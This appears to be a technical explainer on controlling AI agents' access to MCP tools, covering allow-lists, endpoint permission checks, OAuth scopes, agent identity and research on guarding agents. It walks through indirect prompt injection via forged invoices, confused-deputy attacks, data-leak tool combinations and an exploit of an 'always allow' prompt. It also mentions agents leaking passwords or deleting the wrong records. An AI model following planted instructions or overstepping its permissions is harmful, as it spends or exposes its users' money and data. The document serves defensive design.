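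*P* = (*A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *A<sub>n</sub>*) \ (*D*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *D<sub>m</sub>*).

Suppose the firm's list on GitHub contains the servers for mail, invoices and payments, while the list for the clerk's computer contains those for mail, invoices and code:

{mail, invoices, payments} ∩ {mail, invoices, code} = {mail, invoices}.

The clerk's assistant can't use the payment server, which the second list omits, or the code server, which the first list omits. If a third source banned the mail server, only the invoice server would remain. An extra list can therefore never add a server to the permitted set. This protects the company if one administrator approves too much, but it can block legitimate work when two departments forget to coordinate. GitHub lets a company relax this rule by marking its lists as overridable by individual teams.

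By default, Claude Code instead merges the lists of allowed servers from all settings, including the user's own, so the same two lists would permit mail, invoices, payments and code. A clerk could also permit another server by adding it to a personal list. To prevent this, an administrator has to turn on the `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` setting. Bans from every source still apply, as they do in Copilot.

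Copilot's older registry method applies a single registry instead of combining lists. If an employee has Copilot through two organisations with equally strict policies at the same level, the most recently uploaded registry applies. In the example, the employee would have either the payment server or the code server, depending on which organisation uploaded its registry last. Two companies can therefore get different results from approved lists with the same entries.

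### Approving a server and approving a tool

Copilot's approved list identifies whole servers, so a firm that approves its mail provider's server approves both `read_mail` and `send_mail`. To allow only reading, the firm would need a separate rule for individual tools, a second server that offers only reading, or a credential without permission to send. If the provider later adds a tool that forwards all new mail to another email address, a rule that approves the server by its address also allows that tool.

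Approving a tool can also make it available to more agents than the reviewer intended. AWS offers a shared gateway through which a company's agents reach their tools. When an administrator adds a service to the gateway, every agent with access to the gateway can use that service immediately. A company might add `create_payment` for the accounts clerk and find that the sales team's assistant has it too. To enforce authorization, AWS recommends adding a policy that blocks every tool by default and then permits particular agents to use particular tools.

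Separate lists for each team solve part of this problem. The accounts department could have the payment server while the sales team does not. But if a clerk uses one assistant to pay invoices and another to answer suppliers' questions, both assistants would still have the same approved servers, even though the second doesn't need to make payments.

Diviner, Meta's system for investigating technical faults, makes a finer selection. A lead agent divides an investigation among worker agents, giving each one question. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the system builds each worker its own tool list, which combines a small common set, the tools its assigned procedure requires, and any tools the plan specifies for that step. A worker investigating rejected requests might receive only tools for examining data formats, requests and errors. The system removes tools known to change or publish things,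 because human staff decide how to fix the fault.

While working, a Diviner worker can search the registry and add other registered tools to its own list, but not to the other workers' lists. The task-specific lists therefore limit which tools each worker starts with, and the registry limits which ones it can add. In the firm, a similar system could start the supplier-questions assistant with only `read_mail` and `search_invoices`. But if the assistant could add any registered tool, it could still find and add `create_payment`, so the firm would also have to exclude that tool from the assistant's searches.

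Ghosh and colleagues also record the version of each tool that a worker receives and which tools it calls. These records help staff reconstruct a faulty investigation. The services behind the tools still check each query, so registering a tool doesn't grant permission to use it.

### Finding the servers already in use

To find out which servers its employees already use, a company needs an inventory, and different monitoring tools can produce very different inventories.

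*Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) gives an example from a reader who administers Microsoft software. One Microsoft console showed 122 MCP connections, while two others showed five MCP servers. Both numbers could be correct. The first console lists connections that are available or turned on in Copilot, some of which Microsoft enables by default. The others list servers that Microsoft's security software has detected and classified. An available connection could be unused, and an employee could use a server that the security software has not found.

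Even if each of the 122 connections were a separate server, the combined list would have between 122 and 127 servers, depending on how many of the five appear in both lists. It would still omit undetected servers in the settings of coding agents on employees' computers. Network logs can reveal some remote servers but not local ones. Trent therefore recommends checking all these sources and keeping every server that appears in any of them. He identifies remote servers by address and local ones by command and package or file path, so that a server with three labels counts once.

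He also suggests recording each server's tools, login method, users, owner and approval status. Security staff need these details to make decisions about an unfamiliar server, which might only search a public website or might be able to send payments with an employee's account.

MoonPay, a payments company, had no reliable inventory when its employees began connecting AI assistants to internal systems. Its security staff had relied on browser controls, which missed these connections. The Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry* contains MoonPay's account of its response, written with Speakeasy, the vendor that supplied its new controls. After a 30-day trial, MoonPay placed a gateway between its agents and their tools, with permissions for each server, tool and team. The gateway blocks unapproved servers by default.

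MoonPay, the customer, and Speakeasy, the vendor, report that the system now covers more than 200 servers and 60,000 agent sessions. These self-reported figures measure the system's coverage, but not how many harmful calls it prevented or how many servers employees still use outside it. The two companies advise others to record activity before they start blocking it, to see which uses are legitimate. However, a harmful server can keep working until the company starts to enforce its rules.

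### Delay and unapproved use

Careful approval takes staff time. If each of MoonPay's 200 servers had one update a month and each update took two hours to review, the reviews would take 400 hours a month, the work of about two and a half full-time employees. Employees who need a new tool would have to wait while reviewers worked through these updates. A company can shorten the queue by reviewing less thoroughly or by approving package names rather than versions, but then it learns less about the code its agents run.

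Strict refusal can also interrupt work that the company has already approved. If Amp cannot reach the registry, it blocks every MCP server that the affected machine would start. This prevents someone from bypassing the rules by disconnecting the registry, but a technical fault could leave the accounts department without its invoice server. If the registry is on a private network, Amp's own servers cannot reach it, so they block all remote MCP servers.

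When approved tools are slow to arrive or often unavailable, employees have more reason to use an agent program that the company does not control. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because the inventories may miss those programs. The risk also depends on how easily employees can get the same access without a registry entry. A developer who waits two weeks for a database tool may be able to write a small server in an afternoon, or give an agent a database password and let it use the command line.

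Cloudflare tries to make the approved route faster. Employees ask the company's AI governance team for permission to offer an internal resource through MCP, then copy a template that includes logging and password storage and, by default, refuses calls that change data. Cloudflare, which sells the products it describes, says setup takes minutes, but that figure excludes the wait for permission.

The firm could use the same approach for its invoice assistant. With a read-only template, the programmers could publish a new version of `search_invoices` after a short review, while a server that offers `create_payment` would need a full review. Fewer employees would then have to wait for tools that only look up invoices.

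## What a permission check at the endpoint decides

An approved list determines which servers an assistant can connect to. When the assistant orders a payment, the payment system checks the call at its own endpoint. The check can use the call's token and arguments and the payment system's records. It doesn't depend on how the assistant got the tool.

### Five steps, four payments

Suppose the payment provider limits the accounts clerk to €5,000 per payment, and the assistant sends the clerk's token with each call. A thorough check takes five steps.

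1. Is the token genuine and unexpired? Many tokens carry an expiry time and a digital signature that only the issuer can produce. For other kinds, the payment system asks the issuer whether the token is still valid.
2. Did the issuer make the token for this service? The service that a token is meant for is its audience. A token for the mail server fails here, even if it is genuine.
3. Does the token's scope include this action? A token with the scope `payments:read` lets its holder look at payments, and `payments:create` lets the holder make them.
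4. May the holder touch this object? The scope permits payments in general, so the payment system has to look up which invoices and accounts the clerk handles.
5. Do the arguments respect the service's limits?

| Call to `create_payment` | Scopes in the token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €1,240 to Brandt for invoice 4417 | `payments:read`, `payments:create` | Passes all five steps |
| €1,240 to Brandt for invoice 4417 | `payments:read` | Fails at step 3 |
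| €900 for invoice 7702, which belongs to a sister company | `payments:read`, `payments:create` | Fails at step 4 |
| €12,400 to Brandt for invoice 4417 | `payments:read`, `payments:create` | Fails at step 5 |

All four calls fit the tool's schema. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns error code 401 to a missing, invalid or expired token and 403 to a token that lacks the necessary scope. The 403 response should name the missing scope so the client can ask the clerk for it and retry the second call. The clerk can't fix the fourth call this way because the limit is in the payment system's records, not in the token.

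Some developers stop after step 3, so the server accepts the scopes in a token as sufficient and applies no rules of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists this as a common mistake. It also describes an attack on step 4, in which anyone who guesses a shopping basket's identifier can change its contents because the server doesn't check who owns it. The server can prevent this by storing each basket under the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and refusing calls from anyone else that name that basket.

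Step 5 compares each payment with the €5,000 limit separately, so payments of €4,000, €4,000 and €4,400 would all pass, although they add up to €12,400. To stop them, the payment system would also need a daily limit, and would have to add each new payment to the day's earlier ones before comparing the total with that limit.

### What a sound check guarantees

If the payment system applies all five steps to every order, no single order with the clerk's token can move more than €5,000. A forged email may cause the model to order a payment of €124,000, but the system will reject it. The result is the same whether the payment tool came from the official registry, a stranger's website or the firm's own programmers.

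An order sent through `run_code` reaches the same payment system and is subject to the same limit. The firm can therefore rely on the limit even when it has lost track of which tools its agents have.

The guarantee holds only if the agent cannot change the limit or obtain another person's token, every route into the payment system has a check, and the checking software works. Even then, a payment below the limit can serve the wrong purpose.

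### Three principles from 1975

The standard for judging such a check comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for systems that protect data. Three of them apply directly here.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that answers suppliers' questions about their invoices needs only `payments:read`. If an attacker takes it over with a forged email, it can reveal payments but can't make any.

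Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. A payment system would violate this principle if it checked only the first call of the day, or if it checked orders from MCP servers but accepted orders from an older program without checking them. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is difficult when a person and an agent share a token.

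Refusal by default, also called "fail-safe defaults", means that access is denied unless a rule permits it. If the payment provider adds a `cancel_payment` tool and forgets to assign it a scope, nobody can use the tool until somebody notices and fixes the mistake. If access were allowed by default, everyone could use it, and the mistake might stay hidden for months.

MCP's guidance follows these principles in part. It recommends that a client start with a few low-risk scopes for reading and request more when a call needs them. But if a server doesn't name the scopes it needs, the guidance says the client should request every scope the server advertises. The stated reason is that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes suit a particular service, so the user and the login service should decide. This relies heavily on the judgment of a user who may just want to get past the consent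 screen.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a new call needs more scopes, the client requests them along with all the scopes it has requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still uses. An assistant that made one payment in January may therefore still hold `payments:create` in June, unless the login service grants less or somebody withdraws the permission.

### What MCP asks of servers

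MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. MCP makes the rules optional, but a remote server *should* follow them, which in a standard means it needs a good reason not to. A local server should not follow them and should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as a settings file.

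The protocol requires servers to control access to their tools, but they can do so without OAuth. If a server adopts the OAuth rules, many of them are mandatory. The process for the payment provider's remote server is as follows.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server answers with error 401 and the address of a document that names its authorisation server, the service that issues tokens.
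2. The client opens the authorisation server's login page in the clerk's browser. Its request lists the scopes it wants and the address of the payment server.
3. The clerk logs in and approves, and the authorisation server sends a one-time code back to the client.
4. The client exchanges the code for a token. It also has to prove that it started the process, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
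5. The client sends the token with every request, and the payment server checks it each time.

The address in the second step makes the audience check possible, but Model Context Protocol warns that this works only if the authorisation server supports it. If the authorisation server ignores the address, the token may not name its audience, and the payment server can't verify that the token was meant for it.

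These rules took shape over five versions of the protocol.

| Version | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None required for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 introduced, with the MCP server also acting as the authorisation server |
| June 2025 | MCP servers become resource servers, which accept tokens but don't issue them, and must check each token's audience |
| November 2025 | Clients can request further scopes step by step |
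| July 2026 | Clients check which authorisation server answered them, and automatic registration of clients becomes outdated |

The June 2025 version made the largest change, according to *Atlas survey* (2026), a developer's summary of the protocol's history. It let a firm leave the login pages and the issuing of tokens to its identity provider. Previously, whoever wrote a payment server had to handle both.

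The same version banned token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a client's token to another system. If the payment provider's MCP server connects to a bank, it has to refuse tokens meant for the bank and get its own token for requests to the bank. Otherwise someone with a stolen bank token could send orders through the MCP server, and the bank's records might not show where they came from.

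The newest revision, from July 2026, mainly protects how clients obtain tokens. An MCP client may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one of them could trick the client into handing over a code issued by another. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must compare the issuer named in each response with the one they started with. Authorisation servers should name themselves but don't yet have to, so the defence fails with an honest server that leaves its name out. The revision also forbids clients from reusing their own credentials with a different authorisation server.

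The way an authorisation server identifies an unfamiliar client has also changed. Under the old method, Dynamic Client Registration, any program could register itself automatically. Under the new method, the client's developer publishes a description at a web address, which shows who controls that address. The description doesn't identify which program on the clerk's computer will receive the code, so a malicious local program can still pose as a familiar one.

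None of this affects steps 4 and 5 of the check. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that agent identity, authorisation of individual requests, delegation and audit remain outside the specification. Permit.io's *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* argues that OAuth scopes can't determine whether a particular call should run. Both companies sell products to fill this gap, but the specification supports their claims. It contains no rule about invoice 7702 or €5,000, and a general protocol could hardly have one.

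In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) warns that older servers may still follow older rules. OAuth itself may also change. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes meetings in September 2026 at which the OAuth working group asked whether the standard's assumptions still hold for software agents that act with less human involvement. The proposals under discussion are not yet standards.

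### Local tools

Requests to a local server may never go through a remote permission check. The server runs with the permissions of the user who started it, so it can reach that user's files and settings. If the clerk's assistant uses `run_code` to delete a folder of invoices, the operating system checks whether the clerk is allowed to delete the folder, and there is no other check. The clerk is allowed to, so the deletion succeeds.

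A remote check applies again when a local program contacts another service. The firm's invoice database, for example, can reject queries from the local `search_invoices` server. The remote check doesn't protect files, saved passwords or programs on the computer itself.

Host applications often prompt the user before a tool reads a file, but that is a weaker safeguard. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a test of Claude Code, running the older model Haiku 3.5, by the security vendor Ox Security. A malicious MCP server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file, of the kind where developers keep passwords, and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow".

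Model Context Protocol recommends running local servers in a sandbox with few permissions and granting access to particular folders or networks as needed. The firm could also run the servers under a separate user account that can't open the clerk's files. Either measure lets the operating system block a server from opening files it hasn't been given access to.

### Whose identity the endpoint sees

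Steps 3 to 5 depend on who holds the token. An agent can call a service under three kinds of identity, and each leaves a different record in the payment system.

| Identity | Name in the payment system's log | What the log can't distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own token | The clerk | Orders by the clerk and orders by the assistant |
| A service account that several agents share | The service account | The accounts clerk's assistant and the sales team's |
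| The agent's own identity | The invoice assistant | The people the assistant works for |

When the agent uses the clerk's token, the payment system applies the clerk's limits. An OAuth token may also identify the application that requested it, which helps distinguish the agent from a web browser. That identification is lost if the agent logs in with the clerk's password. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes shopping agents that collect a customer's password and one-time code and sign in, so the shop sees an ordinary human login. If an order goes wrong, the shop's records attribute it to the customer.

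Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta answered that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads. That addresses password theft, but the shop still can't recognise the agent. Amazon's terms require agents to include an identifying line of text in their requests, but any program can leave out or copy that line. JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from customer accounts in October.

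A shared service account is the least informative of the three. It needs every permission that any of its users needs, so if one agent makes payments, the account must be able to make them. The payment system then can't refuse the sales team's assistant when it uses the same account, and the firm has to rely on another program to check which agent is calling before the call leaves.

If the assistant has its own identity, the firm can limit it to €500 while the clerk keeps €5,000, and can withdraw its access without locking out the clerk. But if the assistant serves ten people, its name alone doesn't show which of them wanted a payment. Delegation solves this by naming both the assistant and the person it is acting for in the token. The service can then require that both have permission, in which case the lower limit of €500 applies.

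Firms can mix these methods. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) sets up an agent that queries one service on behalf of the employee and uses its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A separate program sends the agent's emails after somebody approves them.

Delegation between companies is still at the draft stage. In October 2026, Meta and the software company Sierra published version 0.1 of the Personal Agent Protocol. It lets a business verify which agent is calling and tie the session to a cryptographic key that the agent holds, so a thief can't use a stolen session without the key. Descope, which sells login software, supports the draft. A shop using Descope can let an agent place orders but not change the customer's payment methods.

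### How servers check callers in practice

Many remote servers make no check at all. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to find 28,715 candidate servers. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 answered correctly. Two researchers inspected 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers.

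Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55% offered their tools without authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed tokens or keys, which often stay valid until somebody replaces them. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database, with more than 5,000 records that anyone could query. The 40.55% therefore shows how often developers leave out authentication, the first step of a permission check, but it is a poor estimate of how many servers endanger somebody.

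OAuth doesn't guarantee a sound permission check either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found 325 flaws, at least one on every server. Many of the flaws could expose data or let an attacker take over an account. The sample was not random. The method required automatic client registration, which fewer than half of the OAuth servers offered, and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls. The sample may therefore be missing better-protected servers.

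In July 2026 Padilla, an independent researcher, confirmed 640 public servers from eleven sources and tested the behaviour of 414 (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). Of those tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Some of the servers without OAuth in both studies may use fixed keys. Padilla also had to get into a server to examine its tools, so the tests probably favoured open servers. Across the confirmed servers, 687 tools could run commands on the machine without access controls, so a stranger could use them without an agent, a registry or a token.

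The population of servers also changes quickly, so any percentage describes only the week in which it was measured. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

Security vendors have published similar results from other samples. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), the vendor Astrix analysed more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived fixed secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. The low OAuth figure is less alarming than it looks, because the sample consists of published code, much of which people run locally, where MCP's rules advise against OAuth. However, `run_code` can read a fixed secret in a settings file.

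In September 2026, Ox Security, also a vendor, analysed 15,465 servers from the official MCP Registry, Cline's marketplace and GitHub's registry. Muncaster reports results on the servers' addresses, not their authentication. Nearly 16% of 5,095 distinct hostnames led to machines outside the United States, and over 2% led to no machine. Some of the dead names were for sale, so a buyer could impersonate the original server. A check at the original endpoint can't prevent this, because the calls no longer reach it.

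There is less evidence on excess permissions. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats, gives examples such as an email-summarising tool that can also delete and send messages, but it doesn't count how many such tools exist. The best numbers come from ordinary cloud software. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are sets of small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers had granted these applications 538,390 permissions. According to an automated analysis, they needed 1,896, or one in 284.

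Wildcards, which grant every permission of a certain kind at once, account for much of that gap. Applications with wildcards could lose 98.69% of their permissions and still work, compared with 61.78% for the rest. Only 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed. Agents may have more unneeded permissions than these applications, because a developer can list what a fixed program will call, but nobody knows in advance which calls an agent will make. A developer who wants the agent to succeed therefore has a reason to grant `payments:*` instead of choosing individual permissions.

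## What the endpoint check misses, and what can be added in front of it

Suppose a fraudster emails the accounts department a forged Brandt invoice for €4,800 that gives the fraudster's account number, and the assistant pays it. The clerk's token is genuine, the clerk handles Brandt's invoices, and the amount is below the €5,000 limit, so the payment system carries out the order. Removing excess permissions would not have prevented this, because the clerk needs the same permission to pay Brandt's real invoices.

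The endpoint check compares a call with a set of permissions. The permissions don't cover why the agent made the call, whose instruction it followed, what it did beforehand, or whether it made a mistake. Developers have proposed extra controls for each gap, and researchers have begun to test them. Several also block a lot of legitimate work.

### Payments for the wrong purpose

A token with the scope `payments:create` covers every payment up to the clerk's limit. The firm could instead tie the permission to a task. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay invoice 4417, the assistant would get a token for that invoice only, and an order for any other invoice would fail.

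Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested task-scoped permissions on 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each task, a language model fetched content it needed, which also contained an instruction unrelated to the user's request. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next call and submitted it under several kinds of permission. Running the model separately for each kind could have produced different calls, such as a deletion in one run and a harmless read in another, for reasons unrelated to the permissions.

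Five models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading such content, and in 2,054 of them they chose an action outside the task. With a broad token, 1,649 of these actions went through, and the rest failed for other reasons. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, none went through, although the models were still easy to mislead. Hagverdiyev notes that a working check of this kind should be expected to let none through.

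In this test, the narrow tokens blocked no call that the task permitted, and a call took about 2 milliseconds with either kind of token. Sending each call to a separate policy program took 14 to 24 milliseconds. After a refusal, the models either took a permitted action or took no action in 54% to 100% of cases, but Hagverdiyev did not check whether they finished the task correctly. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

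Hagverdiyev set the permissions for every task in advance, which a firm can't do for every request a clerk might type. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the task needs. The data were 600 invented tasks from an invented company, with 100 reserved for testing. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding the model's prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%.

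This percentage makes the method look better than it is, because it also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lacked at least one necessary permission, so it would have had to ask for more or give up. Noyan had decided before the experiment that a practical system must keep the share of such tasks below 10% and also meet a standard for precision, but no setting did both. An attacker who can influence the task description can also get the classifier to grant more permissions than the task needs.

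Neither approach detects a forged invoice. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay everything Brandt sent this week, the €4,800 payment is part of the task. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that task-scoped permissions can't determine whether a permitted action serves the user's purpose. In an early trial, a model with such permissions made a legitimate payment twice.

A person can make that judgment if the approval request contains the right facts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that the request describe the external effect, such as an email's recipients and attachment, instead of asking "continue?" For the forged invoice, a clerk who saw only "Brandt, €4,800" would probably approve, so the clerk would also need the account number and a warning that the firm has never paid this account.

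Some systems rely heavily on user approval. Hagverdiyev cites PAuth, which works out permissions from the user's request. PAuth could authorise 71 of 100 ordinary requests without asking the user, and all 100 once the requests were more detailed. It showed a permission prompt for each of 634 hostile calls, so the result depended on the user's answer.

Approval also takes time. If the assistant makes 90 payments a day and a careful check takes two minutes, the clerk spends three hours a day approving payments and has good reason to skim. The firm could require approval only for new accounts and for amounts above €1,000. That rule would catch the forged invoice but miss a €900 fraud if the fraudster's account was already in the supplier records.

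### Instructions from someone other than the user

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file told the compiler to save output under that file's name. The compiler did have permission, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

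A confused deputy is a program that someone leads to use its authority to do something they could not do themselves. In Hardy's example, the operating system applied its rules correctly. It checked the compiler's permission, but nothing in the request showed that a user without permission had chosen the file.

The invoice assistant is in a similar position, since it holds the clerk's token and reads emails from strangers. If it follows an instruction in one of those emails, the stranger gets to use the clerk's authority. The payment system receives the same call whether the clerk or the stranger prompted it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) attributes it to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, received the file name as a separate input.

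Errico and colleagues report a 2025 case in which hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents and email, leak a company's sensitive data. Copilot works with its user's permissions, so a check on those permissions would allow it to read the data, even though the user had not asked it to disclose anything.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names an object and gives permission to use it. Under this scheme, the compiler's user would have needed to supply a capability for the output file, and the user had none for the billing file. A stranger who emails the firm likewise has no permission to spend its money. But this remedy works only if the software can trace each instruction to its author, and a language model's tool call doesn't include who wrote the instruction behind it.

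Some newer designs therefore keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In CaMeL, a 2025 design that Girrens and Wang describe, one model turns the user's request into a program. A separate model reads emails and web pages but can't change the program. Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, works in a similar way:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
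2. A checking program tests the plan against rules on where data may go.
3. If the plan passes, an ordinary program carries it out without adding, removing or reordering steps.

If the plan is to find Brandt's invoice and pay it, no text in the invoice can add a step that emails the supplier list to a stranger. But the forged invoice only has to contain the fraudster's account number, which the correct plan then passes to `create_payment`. The number can also be stored in the agent's memory and used later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user has an agent save an invoice's details on Monday and asks it on Tuesday to pay the invoice they discussed.

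SPA handles this with integrity labels, which record how far the system trusts each piece of data. If a payment tool requires trusted inputs, SPA rejects any plan that takes the account number from an email. The assistant could still pay Brandt using the number in the firm's invoice database if the firm labels the database as trusted. That label only helps if the firm also controls who can enter account numbers in the database.

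Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, with GPT-5.4-nano as the model. With the fixed plan but no labels, the agent completed 53.0% of the 97 tasks, and 0.4% of the 949 attacks succeeded. With labels, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the tasks. The check rejected about half of all plans, typically because they used the output of an untrusted tool in an action that required trusted data. Many ordinary tasks involve this, such as replying to the address in an email.

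On these figures, the labels prevented four attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by almost half. The figures probably understate the labels' value, because a fixed plan already defeats most planted instructions, and the labels are mainly for planted data such as a false account number. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields or raising the trust level of a value after an explicit check. For example, the firm could mark a new account number as trusted after somebody confirms it with Brandt by phone.

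FIDES, another design that Girrens and Wang describe, lets the planning model read tool results and change its plan. FIDES combines the labels of everything the model has read and checks each later call against the combined label. The invoice assistant could then change its plan if an invoice was missing, but after reading a stranger's email it could no longer call a payment tool that requires trusted input.

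### Permitted calls that leak data together

An agent with six tools that read private data and four that send data out has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs that could leak that data. Each endpoint checks only one call in a pair. For example, the invoice database receives a permitted query and the mail system receives a permitted email, but neither has a record that the email contains the query's results.

The danger is greatest when the agent also reads untrusted text. Errico and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Their example is a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email and a customer support system. A stranger who writes a support ticket can then get the agent to send out warehouse data that the stranger could never reach directly.

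*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) treats this as a confused-deputy problem that arises from combining actions. Its gateway, the Agentic Principal Chain, assigns every tool an action type and records the types an agent has used in a session. It refuses any call that would complete a forbidden combination. With the types "read private data" and "send outside", a single rule covers all 24 pairs. Rules for longer sequences can catch an agent that first copies the data elsewhere and sends it from there.

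The restrictions also apply when one agent delegates work to another. Muruaga describes an agent's authority as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*), where *R* is the set of resources it may use, *A* the action types, *D* the classes of data and *X* the forbidden combinations. If an agent with authority *S*<sub>1</sub> delegates to an agent whose role gives it *S*<sub>2</sub>, the second agent gets

(*R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>, *A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *D*<sub>2</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *X*<sub>2</sub>).

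A helper may do only what both its own role and the assistant's permissions allow, and it is bound by both sets of prohibitions. If the invoice assistant may search invoices and make payments, and the helper's role covers searching invoices and sending email, the helper can only search invoices.

Muruaga proves that no forbidden combination can get through if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the gateway processes requests one at a time. If the gateway processed several at once, a read and a send that arrived together could both pass before it had recorded either.

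To test the gateway, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether an attack could trick the model. In AgentDojo, the success rate of attempted data leaks fell to 0%, from 75% to 100% depending on the domain. A separate rule restricts each session to the actions and resources of its declared task. It reduced the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0% and of manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1%. The check took at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of calls on an otherwise idle machine. The agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

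A rule against pairs fits some jobs badly. The invoice assistant reads the mailbox and then emails Brandt that the money is on its way, which is the forbidden combination. The firm would have to make an exception, and a leak could use the same exception. Noyan's invented company forbids combining database access with external email but exempts the finance department, which writes to auditors and vendors, so the rule would not protect an accounts clerk's assistant.

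The timing of the check also matters. Noyan applied pair rules to each department's full set of permissions before any task began. The rules blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions in the pair. Checking calls as they happen, as Muruaga's gateway does, should let most of these tasks through, although Noyan did not test this.

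Tracking the data itself allows finer rules than tracking action types. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may receive it. The assistant could then send Brandt the number of Brandt's own invoice but not another supplier's prices. Somebody has to write a policy for every tool, and a mistake in one can reopen the leak. The `run_code` tool is especially hard to cover because a program can read data and send it out in a single call. A gateway that only receives the call can't separate the two actions, so the firm would also need to cut off the program's network access.

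### Mistakes with valid permission

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Errico and colleagues describe helpful agents that make well-formed calls and follow the available policies, but reveal passwords while fixing a fault or use a more powerful tool than the job requires. The deleted databases that Stein cites are another example. An agent with permission to delete records is also permitted to delete the wrong ones.

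Suppose the firm gives the assistant a `delete_invoices` tool, and the clerk asks it to remove duplicates. The assistant selects 312 invoices, including nine unpaid invoices that are not duplicates. The clerk has permission to delete invoices, so the database accepts the call.

*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway specification that puts a draft between the agent's request and its effect. A risky action goes through four steps.

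1. The agent asks for a preview. The gateway works out what the call would do, here the deletion of 312 invoices, nine of them unpaid.
2. The agent submits the call, and the gateway saves it as a draft without deleting anything.
3. A person approves or rejects the draft. The agent's own credential must not be sufficient for this.
4. After approval, the gateway carries out the call and records the result.

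The agent might change the call after the preview, so the gateway can require a fingerprint that ties the two together. If *t* is the tool, *x* its arguments and *I*(*t*, *x*) the predicted effect, the fingerprint is

*h* = *H*(*C*(*t*, *x*, *I*(*t*, *x*))).

*C* writes the three items in a standard form, and *H* is a hash function, which turns a text into a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes. If the agent adds one invoice to the list, the fingerprints no longer match and the gateway does not execute the call directly.

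The records can also change while the draft waits for approval. Under an optional part of the specification, the gateway takes a second fingerprint of the records and compares it with their current state before acting. If a colleague has since edited one of the invoices, the agent has to request a new preview and a new approval.

OpenPort has the agent attach a key to each intended action so that the gateway can recognize repeated calls. If the connection fails and the agent resends a payment with the same key, the gateway returns the first result instead of paying again. This does not prevent a double payment if the agent starts a new payment for the same invoice, since it would probably create a new key.

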